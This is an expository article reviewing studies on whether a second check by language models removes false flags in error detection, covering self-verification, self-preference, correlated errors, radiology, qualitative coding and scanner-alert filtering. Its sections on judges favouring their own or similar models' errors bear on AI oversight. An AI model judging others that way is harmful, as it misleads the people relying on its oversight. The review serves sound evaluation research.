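In both experiments, the separate programs came mostly from different people or models. When one model makes both passes, its θ for each item is the same both times, so exactly the same items are hard for it. It may also favour its own output, which is called self-preference. To measure the added effect of self-preference, researchers need several models to judge one another's mistakes as well as their own.

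*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open-weight models on five datasets of questions about medical images, such as which organ an image shows or whether it shows a disease. Each model answered the questions and then, in a fresh context, judged whether its own answers were correct. Accepting a wrong answer corresponds to keeping a false flag.

The models accepted 71.0% of their own wrong answers and, based on the averages that Jin and colleagues report, about 81% of their right ones. By the odds rule, acceptance multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.15. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the model accepted wrong answers at a higher rate than it rejected right ones.

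A lenient checker would accept many wrong answers from any model. To test whether models are especially likely to accept their own, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers without revealing which model had written them. They then adjusted for each checker's general leniency and for how convincing each model's errors were to the others. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times higher if the answer was its own. A model that accepts 60% of comparable errors by others would therefore accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

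A model may repeat a mistake because whatever led it to report a fracture the first time leads it to do so again. It would then accept "fracture" from any source, but that particular error appears most often in its own answers. This explanation is simpler than a bias towards its own work. The checkers were not told who had written an answer, and the prompt had asked for concise answers, which leave little personal style to recognise.

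Jin and colleagues also checked whether the models favoured their own answers, right or wrong. On a balanced set of 1,200 answers, a model accepted its own right answers about 10 percentage points more often than other models' right answers. For wrong answers, the gap was about 18 points. So a model checking flags favours its own, both true and false, but on average it favours its false ones more. The 7-point difference between these gaps is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 2 to 12 points, and one model, Gemma 4, accounts for much of it. No single model showed a clear difference after correction for multiple tests.

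### Hiding the answer does not help much

Hiding a model's original answer when it checks a question again rarely leads it to the correct one. When the models solved known failures again without seeing their original answers, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. In a separate scoring of 1,503 such failures, only 8.3% of the new answers were correct. The models therefore repeated their mistakes mainly because they got the question wrong again, rather than because the original answer swayed them.

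Having the right image wasn't enough either. When Jin and colleagues replaced each image with the most similar one in the same dataset, usually one used for the same type of question, the models still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before and 70% of the right ones. In a smaller test, marking the relevant part of the image or cropping to it didn't reliably help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

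A narrower question worked better. When the model's answer disagreed with a second, independent answer, Jin and colleagues asked for the one visible difference that would decide between them. A new session then looked for that difference without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the first check had accepted, but also overturned 12.1% of the right ones.

MirageCheck, a repair method developed from this test, re-examines only the answers that the ordinary check accepts. Suppose the original answer places a shadow in the left lung.

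1. The model answers again without seeing the original and says "right lung". A step without access to the image turns the disagreement into a neutral question, such as "On which side is the shadow?"
2. A fresh session sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
3. Another step compares the recorded observation with both answers, in random order, without knowing which was the original. The original survives only if the observation supports it.

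MirageCheck reduced the share of wrong answers accepted from 71% to between 40% and 45%, depending on which of the paper's averages is used, but it also rejected more right answers. On one dataset, PMC-VQA, the acceptance rate fell from 72% to 40% for wrong answers and from 85% to 69% for right ones. The ratio of the right-answer rate to the wrong-answer rate, which corresponds to r1/r0, rose from 1.18 to 1.70. Even with this improvement, a list with eleven false flags for every true one would still have more than six for every true one after such a check.

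MirageCheck needs about nine model calls per answer, so Jin and colleagues compared it with a majority vote over nine ordinary checks. Among the answers that every method judged, the vote accepted 76% of the wrong ones and MirageCheck accepted 56%. The vote also rejected fewer right answers, 11% versus 25%. The extra calls alone therefore don't explain why MirageCheck accepts fewer wrong answers.

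In another experiment, the models judged claims about whether a region's centre lay left or right of the image's midpoint, or above or below it. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it included the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. Relevant evidence mattered more than extra information. But a checker that is right only 57% of the time when given the deciding fact is weak. On sampled benchmarks, false acceptance was also 22 to 34 percentage points higher for medical images than for general ones. For both reasons, the 71% figure is not a good estimate for a leading model that reviews code.

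### Self-checking compared with checking others

Lu and colleagues tested 37 models on a wider range of tasks, using nine benchmarks that included mathematics, logic puzzles and factual questions. Verifier gain is the checker's precision minus the solver's accuracy. It is how much the solver's accuracy would rise if it could keep trying until the checker accepted a solution. In trials with 144 solver-checker pairs, verifier gain predicted the actual improvement better when the solver had ten attempts than when it had three.

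Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checking solutions by other models in the same family, and most from checking solutions by models in other families. Among the 21 models in the main comparison, better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Checkers also accepted more wrong solutions when the text resembled what they would have written.

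Lu and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models gain little from checking their answers because they already check themselves while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of solutions from the Qwen3 family and 73% from DeepSeek's models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. If a reviewer reconsiders each flag before reporting it, it has already removed the easy false alarms, so a separate check by the same model is more like the third pass in the earlier example than the second. The explanation is plausible but rests on a keyword count in four families, which differ in many other ways.

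Part of the difference in gain may also come from the solver's accuracy rather than from bias. A solver that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from any checker. When a strong model checks itself, the solver is also strong, while the average for other families includes weaker solvers with more room to improve. This limit can't explain the higher acceptance rate for wrong solutions, because that rate counts only the solver's mistakes, but a strong solver's mistakes may be harder for any checker to spot.

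Pandit and colleagues' data on proofs suggest that some models' errors are harder to catch, even for other models. Three leading models of 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, produced 200 solutions to olympiad problems, and human experts labelled each of the 1,860 steps as correct or incorrect. Each model then checked the solutions of all three. Gemini and GPT-5 both caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's proofs, so self-preference may not explain Gemini's poor result on its own work. All three models found Claude's errors the easiest to catch, even Claude, which marked most steps as correct whoever wrote them.

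Self-preference alone would not produce that pattern. Gemini's errors seem to have been hard for strong checkers in general to catch. Authorship also seemed to have some effect, because Gemini accepted about 93% of the correct steps in its own proofs but only 85% of those in GPT-5's. As in the medical study, the model was better at keeping right answers when they were its own.

### Errors that different models share

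How much it helps to have a different model do the second check depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this with multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models both get a four-option question wrong, they would choose the same wrong option a third of the time by chance. Pairs of the 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard did so 60% of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance.

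Related models agreed more often. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and a shared base architecture by about 8. But two models of average accuracy with neither in common still agreed on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong, so most of the agreement above chance was not due to a shared developer or base architecture.

Models from different companies can also make the same errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

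More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models when they compared models of similar ability from different developers. Their similarity measure, called CAPA, starts with how often two models choose the same option, weighted by the probability that each gives to it. It then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that agreement could exceed that level:

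CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy predicts, and a score of 1 means they agree completely. Without the correction for accuracy, any two accurate models would look similar because both are usually right.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Each judge gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%. Kim and colleagues found a similar bias. A judge that relies on its own answers marks a wrong answer correct if it would have made the same mistake,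 so it overrates weaker models, particularly those from its own company.

These figures do not show why models agree. The chance levels assume that all wrong options are equally tempting, but a question may include one wrong option that matches a common mistake. Errors in the answer key would also make good models look alike, because they would all give the same right answer and be marked wrong. Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't fully explain why similarity rises with ability. Shared training data could be another cause. All of these results come from multiple-choice tests, and agreement on false flags in code could be higher or lower.

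### What happens if another model does the second check

If false flags came only from code that misleads everyone, switching to another model of equal skill for the check would not help. The team would need a better model or a different kind of evidence, such as the results of running the code. If false flags came only from the first model's weaknesses, any competent model without those weaknesses would remove most of them.

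Littlewood and Miller extended the difficulty model in 1989 to cover the cases in between. If θA and θB are the chances that models A and B wrongly flag the same function, the chance that both do so is

E[θA × θB] = E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)

where the covariance measures how far the functions that are hard for one model are also hard for the other. Suppose both models have the difficulties from the earlier example, with 10% of functions hard and the rest easy:

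| Share of A's hard functions that are also hard for B | False flags from A that B keeps |
|---|---|
| All | 50% |
| Half | 28% |
| None | 5.6% |

When models A and B have no hard functions in common, B is especially reliable on the functions that fool A, so its second check keeps fewer false alarms than the 10% an independent check would keep.

The medical data allow a rough estimate of how much switching models would help with real models. A model accepted 71% of its own wrong answers and was about 18 points more likely to accept its own than another model's. If that difference holds in the main experiment, switching to one of the other five models would cut acceptance of wrong answers to about 53%, and of right answers from about 81% to 71%. The ratio r1/r0 would rise from 1.15 to about 1.3, but these checkers would still keep more than half of one another's false flags.

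The other experiments also suggest that both explanations are partly right. It is hard to explain why checking across families helps by common difficulty alone, and hard to explain GPT-5's trouble with Gemini's proofs by private weaknesses. Switching models is therefore likely to help, but less than it would if their errors were independent. It may also help less between two leading models than between two weaker ones, because accurate models tend to share more errors.

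*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) cites an experiment by Tsui (2025) that kept the errors the same and changed only their apparent source. On average, the fourteen models tested failed to correct errors in their own output 64.5% of the time, although they could correct identical errors from an outside source. Since the errors were equally difficult in both cases, something about the model's own output made correction less likely. Adding the word "Wait" reduced these failures by 89.3%, which suggests that the models had the knowledge to fix many of the errors but didn't use it. The experiment didn't test how well models filter errors they have already flagged.

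### Is there a limit to what repeated self-checks can reveal?

Brilliant offers a mathematical argument for why repeated self-checks add so little. It uses mutual information, which measures in bits how much one fact reduces uncertainty about another. Let G be a model's answer, T whether it is correct, and S the score that a checker gives it. Z describes the blind spots that the model and the checker share. Brilliant assumes that once G and Z are known, S says nothing more about whether the answer is correct. It follows that

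I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

The check can provide no more information about correctness than the shared blind spots do. The same limit holds for any number of checks if the assumption is suitably extended. If ten checkers all have the same blind spot, their ten approvals may provide little more evidence than one.

The proof is valid, but its result depends mostly on the assumption. If Z is defined broadly enough to include everything about whether the answer is correct, the inequality rules out nothing. Brilliant acknowledges this and says that Z needs a definition that doesn't depend on the failures it is supposed to explain, such as a fixed list of known error types. Even then, the limit could be high, so the inequality alone doesn't show that self-checking is weak.

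In the difficulty model, Z can stand for the chance that the language model flags a particular item. Repeated passes measure this chance more precisely but can't reveal anything else. If the language model flags some error-free functions 70% of the time and some real errors 70% of the time, even a million passes can't distinguish them. A few passes are still useful because one pass is a poor measure of that chance, which is why the second pass in the earlier example removed nearly all the false flags on easy functions.

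Another of Brilliant's results is easier to use because it depends only on how often a checker accepts wrong answers. If the checker accepts nearly all of them, its approval is almost worthless as evidence. For flags, this follows from the odds rule. Since r1 can't be higher than 1, a check can multiply the odds that a flag is true by at most 1/r0. At the 71% acceptance rate in the medical study, that limit is 1.41. Starting from 9 true flags and 99 false ones, such a check could not raise precision above about 11%, even if it kept every true flag.

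## Where second checks have removed false flags

Some second checks do much better than those of the medical-image models, including a few in which one model made both passes.

### Half as many false flags in radiology reports

The findings section of a radiology report describes what the scan shows, and the impression interprets it. The two sometimes contradict each other. In one report, the findings placed a calcified blood vessel in the right thalamus and the impression placed it in the left.

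Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, looked for such errors in 1,000 reports from a public hospital database. They left out reports that doctors had already marked as wrong, so errors were rare. They compared three set-ups:

- **Single prompt.** OpenAI's o3 read the whole report, looked for errors and ruled out false alarms, all in one prompt.
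- **Extraction added.** A much cheaper model, GPT-4.1-nano, first cut the report down to its findings and impression. o3 then did the same combined task.
- **Separate check added.** After extraction, o3 only listed candidate errors. A new o3 session then judged each candidate.

Two physicians screened every flag, and two radiologists made the final decision.

| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
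|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 12 | 179 | 6.3% |
| Extraction added | 13 | 151 | 7.9% |
| Separate check added | 14 | 74 | 15.9% |

The number of reports that needed human review fell from 192 to 88, though the counts for the single prompt add up to 191. True precision may be somewhat higher because the reviewers counted typing errors and anything they couldn't confirm from the images as false flags.

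The data don't establish that the separate check caused the whole drop from 151 false flags to 74. According to the paper, the check ran on 88 candidates, which is also the number of flags left at the end. An earlier version, *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025), shows the same match in two further sets of 300 chest X-ray reports, with 15 candidates checked and 15 flags left in one, and 19 and 19 in the other. If these counts are literal, the check rejected nothing and the improvement came from the new detection prompt, but they may include only the candidates that survived. Either way, we can't work out r1 or r0. Using the 13 true flags in the second row as the "before" list would give an r1 of 14/13, or 108%, which is impossible for a filter.

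For the same reason, the 14 errors can't show that the check dropped no real ones. Each set-up was a separate run with its own first pass. If the full pipeline's detector had flagged 17 real errors and its check had dropped three, the result would still be 14. The full pipeline found every error that the simpler ones found, which is reassuring, but its check could have dropped errors that only its own detector had flagged, and nobody reviewed the rejected candidates. Nobody searched the unflagged reports for errors either, so recall is unknown for all three set-ups. With so few errors, a modest loss would also be easy to miss.

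Two radiologists classified 30 of the remaining false flags from each set-up by type. Extraction eliminated false flags about page headers and patient histories. If the radiologists' samples are scaled up to the full lists, these account for roughly 18 of the 28 false flags that disappeared at that step. Extraction was less useful where the text was already clean. On one of the chest X-ray sets, adding it to the single prompt raised the number of false flags from 22 to 41.

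Kim, Lee and colleagues stress that the separate check removed flags that came from confusing different parts of the body or from minor spelling issues. But those made up only about 10 of the 77 false flags it removed. About 64 came from two harder categories: acceptable wording that o3 wanted to rephrase, and supposed contradictions that the report didn't support. These categories also made up nearly all the false flags that remained. So the last set-up seems to have roughly halved the difficult false flags as well as removing those about body parts and spelling.

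The result also depended on the model. When the smaller o4-mini replaced o3 in both detection and checking, it found 12 errors with a precision of only 8.1%. This is about the same as o3 without a separate check, so splitting the work into two steps was not enough by itself for high precision.

### A check built from known mistakes

Social scientists often label passages of text by theme, which they call qualitative coding. Wrongly labeling a passage as fitting a theme is much like raising a false flag. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label 3,149 emails in which members of the Apache Software Foundation discussed whether software projects had met its standards. The six themes included how well a project followed the foundation's policies.

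GPT-4o did well on a small test set but applied several labels too freely to the full collection. One of the researchers read 60 labelled emails for each theme and found that between 8% and 53% of the labels were wrong, depending on the theme. GPT-4o made two kinds of mistakes. It sometimes applied a label without following the theme's definition, such as "mentor engagement" for an email that merely mentioned a mentor. It also labelled emails in which the writer was debating whether a criterion should count, not saying whether the project met it.

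The team wrote a second prompt to check for these two mistakes and used it on the four themes with the most false labels. They gave GPT-4o the email, the theme's definition and its own earlier reason for the label, and asked whether either mistake applied. Early versions of the prompt rejected too many labels, because GPT-4o would find one bad reason and overlook a good one. The team therefore told it to keep a label if any valid reason remained. For the mentor engagement theme, they also told it to be suspicious of writers who say they are mentors but don't connect this to the state of the project.

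The published percentages work out to these counts:

| Theme | True labels kept | False labels kept | r1 | r0 | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 21 of 28 | 5 of 32 | 0.75 | 0.16 | 47% | 81% |
| Technical and market appeal | 30 of 32 | 7 of 28 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 53% | 81% |
| Cultural alignment | 41 of 44 | 4 of 16 | 0.93 | 0.25 | 73% | 91% |
| Policy compliance | 48 of 48 | 5 of 12 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 80% | 91% |

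Across the four themes, the check removed 67 false labels and 12 true ones. Recall fell by a quarter for mentor engagement but did not fall for policy compliance. This is a good result for a model checking its own work with its own reasoning in view.

It is probably somewhat optimistic, though, because the team wrote the prompt after studying the same emails. They also estimated performance on 150 new emails, partly using the earlier audit. F1 rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor engagement, from 0.52 to 0.69 for technical and market appeal, and by about 0.05 for the other two. The two large gains are doubtful because, together with the published label rates, they imply that the check increased the number of true labels by about a fifth, and a filter can only remove labels. GPT-4o had also applied each of those two labels to only six or seven of the 150 emails, so the audit counts are a better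 guide.

Part of the improvement may not have required a second check. Dunivin and colleagues saw the first pass's mistakes before they decided that debates about a criterion shouldn't count, so the first prompt didn't include that rule. They didn't test whether adding it to the first prompt would have worked just as well.

### Filtering another tool's alerts

Many companies scan their code with static analysers, which follow fixed rules. To avoid missing bugs, these tools often treat impossible paths through a program as possible. Suppose a function divides by `count`, but an earlier line exits if `count` is zero. An analyser that fails to connect the two lines will warn about division by zero. A language model that reads both lines can identify the warning as false.

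Scanners often raise false alarms because their rules are limited, and those limits need not mislead a model. A model should therefore share fewer false alarms with a scanner than with its own first pass, which would lower r0. This is plausible, but the scanner studies here don't test it directly, since none has a model filter both its own flags and a scanner's on the same code.

In *Towards Effective Complementary Security Analysis using Large Language Models*, Wagner, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried to remove a scanner's false alerts without losing any real weaknesses. Each language model read the alert and the source file, reasoned step by step, and scored its agreement with the scanner from 0 to 10. The best models did this five times per alert. The researchers then looked for the highest cutoff score at which a model rejected no real weaknesses.

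On a public benchmark with known answers, the scanner had raised 275 true alerts and 128 false ones. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B each removed 80 of the false alerts and no true ones, so r1 was 1 and r0 was 0.375. Precision rose from 68% to 85%. Dropping every alert rejected by at least one of GPT-4o, Qwen and Microsoft's Phi-4 removed 102 false alerts and still no true ones. But all three models accepted the other 26 false alerts. If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted only about seven.

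The models did less well on a real software project, where three security experts had judged 114 alerts from five scanners and found 49 true and 65 false. Phi-4 removed 22 of the false alerts and none of the true ones. The other 43 false alerts remained (r0 = 0.66), so precision rose only from 43% to 53%. GPT-4o removed 24 false alerts but also removed one true alert.

Wagner and colleagues also needed the correct answers to choose the cutoffs. GPT-4o's best cutoff was 6 on the benchmark but 2 on the real project, so a team with unlabelled alerts wouldn't have known which to use. They had also selected models that lost no real weaknesses on the benchmark. Llama 3.1 70B removed 111 false alerts there but lost some real weaknesses. The study shows that a filter can remove many false alerts with no observed losses, but it doesn't give a setting that guarantees this on new code.

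### The same models with better information

The clearest evidence of what makes a check work comes from Tencent. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues tested four models on 433 alerts from the company's own scanner, 105 of them true. Developers had judged each alert during normal work, and other reviewers had checked their verdicts. Each model judged every alert in several ways. This table shows the results for two of the models, starting from a precision of 24%:

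| What the model received | Claude Opus 4: r1 | r0 | Precision | GPT-4o: r1 | r0 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.83 | 0.74 | 26% | 0.66 | 0.55 | 28% |
| Examples of true and false alerts | 0.74 | 0.28 | 46% | 0.64 | 0.57 | 26% |
| Surrounding code | 0.72 | 0.11 | 68% | 0.84 | 0.16 | 63% |
| Conditions for reaching the bug | 0.88 | 0.06 | 83% | 0.75 | 0.02 | 93% |

With a plain prompt, the four models could hardly tell true alerts from false ones, with r1/r0 between 1.1 and 1.3. The "surrounding code" method added the functions that call the suspicious code or are called by it, often hundreds of lines. The last method, which some of the same researchers had developed earlier, uses static analysis to find the conditions the program must meet to reach the suspicious line. The model then judges whether those conditions can all hold together, using the surrounding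 code to help. The last method raised r1/r0 to between about 15 and 40.

Even the best versions lost a lot of real bugs. Claude with the last method removed about 308 false alerts and lost about 13 true ones, or about 24 false alerts for each true one. At Tencent, people spend about 20 minutes on a false alert over two rounds of review, so the filter saves about eight hours of work for each real bug it loses. That is not worth it if the bug is serious. No model with either of the last two methods reached the 90% recall that the company expects. Du and colleagues suggest using the filter to replace one of the two rounds of human review, not both.

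The 433 alerts were also easier to check than the full stream of alerts, because the researchers excluded alerts with missing code and cases that reviewers couldn't settle. They estimate that more than 90% of all alerts are false. If exactly 90% were false and Claude's keep rates stayed the same, precision after the check would be about 62%, not 83%. The keep rates would probably be worse too, since this kind of check depends on having the relevant code.

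Complicated code remained a problem. The alerts that every method got wrong were in functions that averaged 96 lines longer than usual and had 21 more conditional statements. Intricate conditions also cause many of the scanner's false alarms, so the scanner and the models share some weaknesses.

### What the successful checks have in common

Every successful second check in this section followed a first pass that flagged too many errors. Over-flagging gives the second check false flags to remove, but doesn't help it tell them from true ones. At Tencent, 76% of the alerts were false, and the plain prompt still barely worked.

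A second check helps less when the first pass is more careful. Dunivin and colleagues didn't use their check on the two themes with the fewest false labels. In one of these, 7 of the 60 audited labels were false. If the check had performed as it did on the other four themes together, it would have removed about five false labels and lost about four true ones. They recommend making the first pass generous when a check will follow, so that the first pass catches more true cases. This makes sense if the check has a high r1, but they didn't compare a generous first pass with a strict one.

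A second check also works better when someone can describe what causes the false flags. The Apache emails are the best example, though some causes there seem easier to describe than others. The check removed 27 of 32 false labels for mentor engagement, where most mistakes broke an explicit rule in the definition. It removed only 7 of 12 for policy compliance, where more mistakes involved the subtler difference between debating a criterion and applying it. The numbers are small, and the mentor engagement check also had extra instructions. At Tencent, examples of true and false alerts helped Claude a great deal but did not help GPT-4o.

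The radiology pipeline may have improved when detection and checking became separate prompts partly because the second check answers a narrower question. But Tencent's plain prompt also asked about one alert at a time, so a narrow question isn't enough. The radiology check also applied a very strict standard, counting a flag only if every trained radiologist would agree with it. A stricter standard can remove false flags by rejecting more flags of all kinds, real errors included, which lowers r1 as well as r0.

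The strongest evidence supports giving the second check information that the first pass lacked or didn't use. In the Tencent comparison, which held the models, alerts and labels constant, r1/r0 rose more than tenfold when the models received the relevant conditions and code. Agents that can look up information may get a similar benefit. In *Sifting the Noise* (2026), the best of several coding agents identified 93.3% of one scanner's false alerts on real Java code as false, an r0 of about 0.07. That figure doesn't include the real vulnerabilities an agent rejects, and results varied with the agent, the model and the type of vulnerability.

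Jin and Chen tested a filter that uses the model's own proposed fix to judge whether the original code was wrong. On one set of programming problems, the share of correct solutions that GPT-4o rejected fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while the share of faulty solutions it missed rose from 0% to 1.8%. The filter therefore kept about a third of the false flags (r0 ≈ 0.33) and nearly all of the real ones (r1 ≈ 0.98). These values are approximate because the filter may do more than drop flags. Gemini 2.0 Flash missed slightly fewer faulty solutions after the filter than before, which dropping flags alone can't explain.

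The information added for the second check has to be relevant to the decision. In a preliminary test with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, Wagner and colleagues found that general descriptions of each type of weakness didn't measurably improve results when the model already had the scanner's details and the source file. The added information can also be a clearer explanation of what should count, which GPT-4o had when it rechecked the Apache emails without new evidence about the projects. A team can look for missing information by reading a sample of false flags and asking what the first pass would have needed to know to avoid each one.

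## How a second check loses real errors, and how to notice

When precision rises after a team changes its second check, the check may have become better at telling real errors from false alarms, or it may only have become stricter and now drop more of both.

### Better discrimination or a stricter cutoff

Signal detection theory, a standard way to analyse yes-or-no decisions made on uncertain evidence, separates the two changes. It uses the same picture as the earlier comparison with a stricter first pass, with a score for each flag, a cutoff, and two overlapping bell curves of equal width, here for true and false flags. The distance between the centres of the curves measures discrimination and is called d′ ("d-prime"):

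d′ = z(r1) − z(r0)

Here z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A checker that keeps the same share of true and false flags has a d′ of 0. A second formula gives the position of the cutoff, or threshold, with higher values for a stricter check:

c = −(z(r1) + z(r0)) / 2

Moving the cutoff raises or lowers r1 and r0 together and leaves d′ unchanged. The table illustrates this with the earlier invented reviewer, which flagged 40 of 50 real errors and 95 error-free functions. The middle two rows show the same checker at two cutoffs.

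| | d′ | r1 | r0 | True flags left | False flags left | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | | | | 40 | 95 | 30% | 80% |
| Lenient cutoff | 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 38 | 53 | 42% | 76% |
| Strict cutoff | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 24 | 10 | 70% | 48% |
| Better checker | 2.6 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 38 | 16 | 70% | 76% |

A team that started with the lenient cutoff could reach 70% precision by tightening the cutoff or by finding a better checker. The stricter cutoff would lose 14 more real errors, while the better checker would lose no additional ones. In the Tencent results, for example, Claude discriminated better when it received the conditions for reaching each bug. Its d′ rose from about 0.3 to about 2.7, and it kept slightly more of the true alerts.

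### A judge that saw more code and lost more real flaws

In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had to choose between several ways of confirming flags. An agent skill is a package of scripts and written instructions that adds an ability to an AI agent, such as booking travel. The researchers scanned all 48,682 skills in ClawHub, a public registry, for code that might let an attacker's text run as a command on the user's computer. Their scanner flagged 848 skills. One researcher reviewed every flag by hand, discussed disputed cases with a second, and confirmed 315.

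They then tested whether an automatic check could have replaced this work. One language-model judge saw a few lines around the dangerous command, and another saw the whole function. A third method used fixed rules to remove known harmless patterns. The published percentages work out to about these counts:

| | True flags kept (of 315) | False flags kept (of 533) | Precision | Recall | False flags removed per true flag lost |
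|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 314 | 435 | 41.9% | 99.7% | 98 |
| Judge, nearby lines | 285 | 190 | 60.0% | 90.5% | 11 |
| Judge, whole function | 200 | 101 | 66.5% | 63.5% | 4 |

Recall here is the share of the 315 confirmed flaws that a judge keeps, so it is the same as r1. The whole-function judge has the highest precision of the three. It removed 89 more false flags than the nearby-lines judge, but it also lost 85 more real flaws.

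The whole-function judge was stricter, and it was also worse at telling true flags from false ones, with a d′ of about 1.2 compared with 1.7 for the nearby-lines judge. If the nearby-lines judge had used a cutoff strict enough to keep only 200 true flags, it would probably have kept about 50 false ones, half as many as the whole-function judge. Li, Guo and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that a whole function contains more code that looks like a safeguard.

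Some of the "lost" flaws may be disagreements about definitions. A second researcher independently labelled all 848 cases and agreed only moderately well with the first (a kappa of 0.645, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They mostly disagreed about whether the agent or the person running it controls a particular setting, and a model could also get this wrong.

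The same researchers looked for skills that print passwords or other credentials where the agent can read them. Only 22 of 433 flags were real. The judge raised precision from 5% to between 81% and 89% by removing nearly all of the 411 false flags, but it also rejected 5 or 6 of the 22 real leaks. Its d′ was about 3, so even a check that distinguishes real errors from false alarms much better than most can have a cutoff that is too strict for serious errors.

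The scanner's final stage also filtered warnings, but with rules instead of a model. For example, it drops a warning about the command `eval`, which runs text as code, when the code calls `model.eval`, a harmless function with a similar name. On 159 hand-labelled warnings, the filter kept 103 of the 104 real ones. The researchers also read 50 randomly chosen warnings that it had discarded, and none was real. With a sample of that size, up to about 6% of the discarded warnings could still be real. The rules rarely discard real errors because they remove a warning only for a specific, known reason, but this also means they leave most false warnings in place.

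### Agents that dismiss different errors

*Sifting the Noise*, by Xiong and Zhang, shows how much the loss of real errors can vary between systems. Running on GPT-5, the coding agent OpenHands removed 93.3% of one scanner's false alerts, but it also dismissed 12 of the 18 real vulnerabilities it judged. The table compares it with the same agent running on other models, and with one model given a single prompt without an agent. The sample had 50 alerts, but the GPT-5 agent returned a result for only 48.

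| | Real vulnerabilities dismissed | False alerts removed | Precision after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands with DeepSeek Chat | 0 of 19 | 12 of 31 | 50% |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 19 | 21 of 31 | 63% |
| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 12 of 18 | 28 of 30 | 75% |
| DeepSeek Chat, single prompt | 11 of 19 | 21 of 31 | 44% |

Among the three OpenHands versions, those with higher precision also lost more real vulnerabilities. GPT-5's higher precision came from strictness, since it separated real vulnerabilities from false alarms less well than Claude did (d′ of about 1.1 versus 1.7). DeepSeek with a single prompt separated them poorly, with a d′ of only about 0.3. The choice of agent also mattered. With Claude, OpenHands dismissed two real vulnerabilities, Aider four and SWE-agent five. These counts are small, and one person labelled most of the alerts, so the ranking could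 easily change on another sample.

A larger test gives a clearer picture of which errors disappear. Xiong and Zhang ran SWE-agent with Claude on a benchmark of small programs with deliberately planted weaknesses. It had been their best configuration for removing false alerts, leaving only 6.3% of the benchmark's safe programs flagged. Of 1,411 real weaknesses, it dismissed 314, or 22%. The losses were very uneven:

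| Type of weakness | Real ones dismissed |
|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 0.4% |
| SQL injection | 1.1% |
| Command injection | 2.4% |
| Missing secure-cookie setting | 50% |
| Trust boundary violation | 77% |
| Weak cryptography | 77% |
| Weak hashing | 85% |

The last four types account for about 290 of the 314 losses. In an injection attack, the agent can follow the attacker's text through the code to where it does harm. But judging whether a hashing method is too weak requires outside knowledge and an understanding of what the program protects. Xiong and Zhang report that the agent sometimes treated these alerts as advice about good practice, or assumed protections that didn't exist.

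A more lenient cutoff would not fully solve this. Many of the false alerts that survived were also about weak cryptography, so the agent was poor at telling true alerts from false ones on that topic. In the surviving cases that the researchers inspected, it had kept the alert because of a different problem it noticed in the same file, code that shows users internal error details.

### Too little context, or no verdict at all

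A real error can look harmless if the code that makes it dangerous is somewhere else. Li, Guo and colleagues examined 100 skills in which a credential might reach a print statement but nothing near that statement suggested one. Six did leak a credential, and five of those read it in a different function or file from the print statement. A judge given only the nearby lines would have had little reason to keep those five flags.

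Xiong and Zhang tested the effect of missing context by preventing SWE-agent from reading other files. On 50 alerts from recent C and C++ projects, the full agent confirmed 27 of 28 real problems and dismissed the other. The restricted agent dismissed none but confirmed only 12. It answered "unknown" in all 26 cases that only the full agent got right. For example, one alert about a number growing too large depended on a type defined in a separate header file.

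If the system reports only confirmed flags, it loses more than half of the real errors, even though the model never marked any of them as false alarms. Also keeping the flags marked "unknown" prevents this loss.

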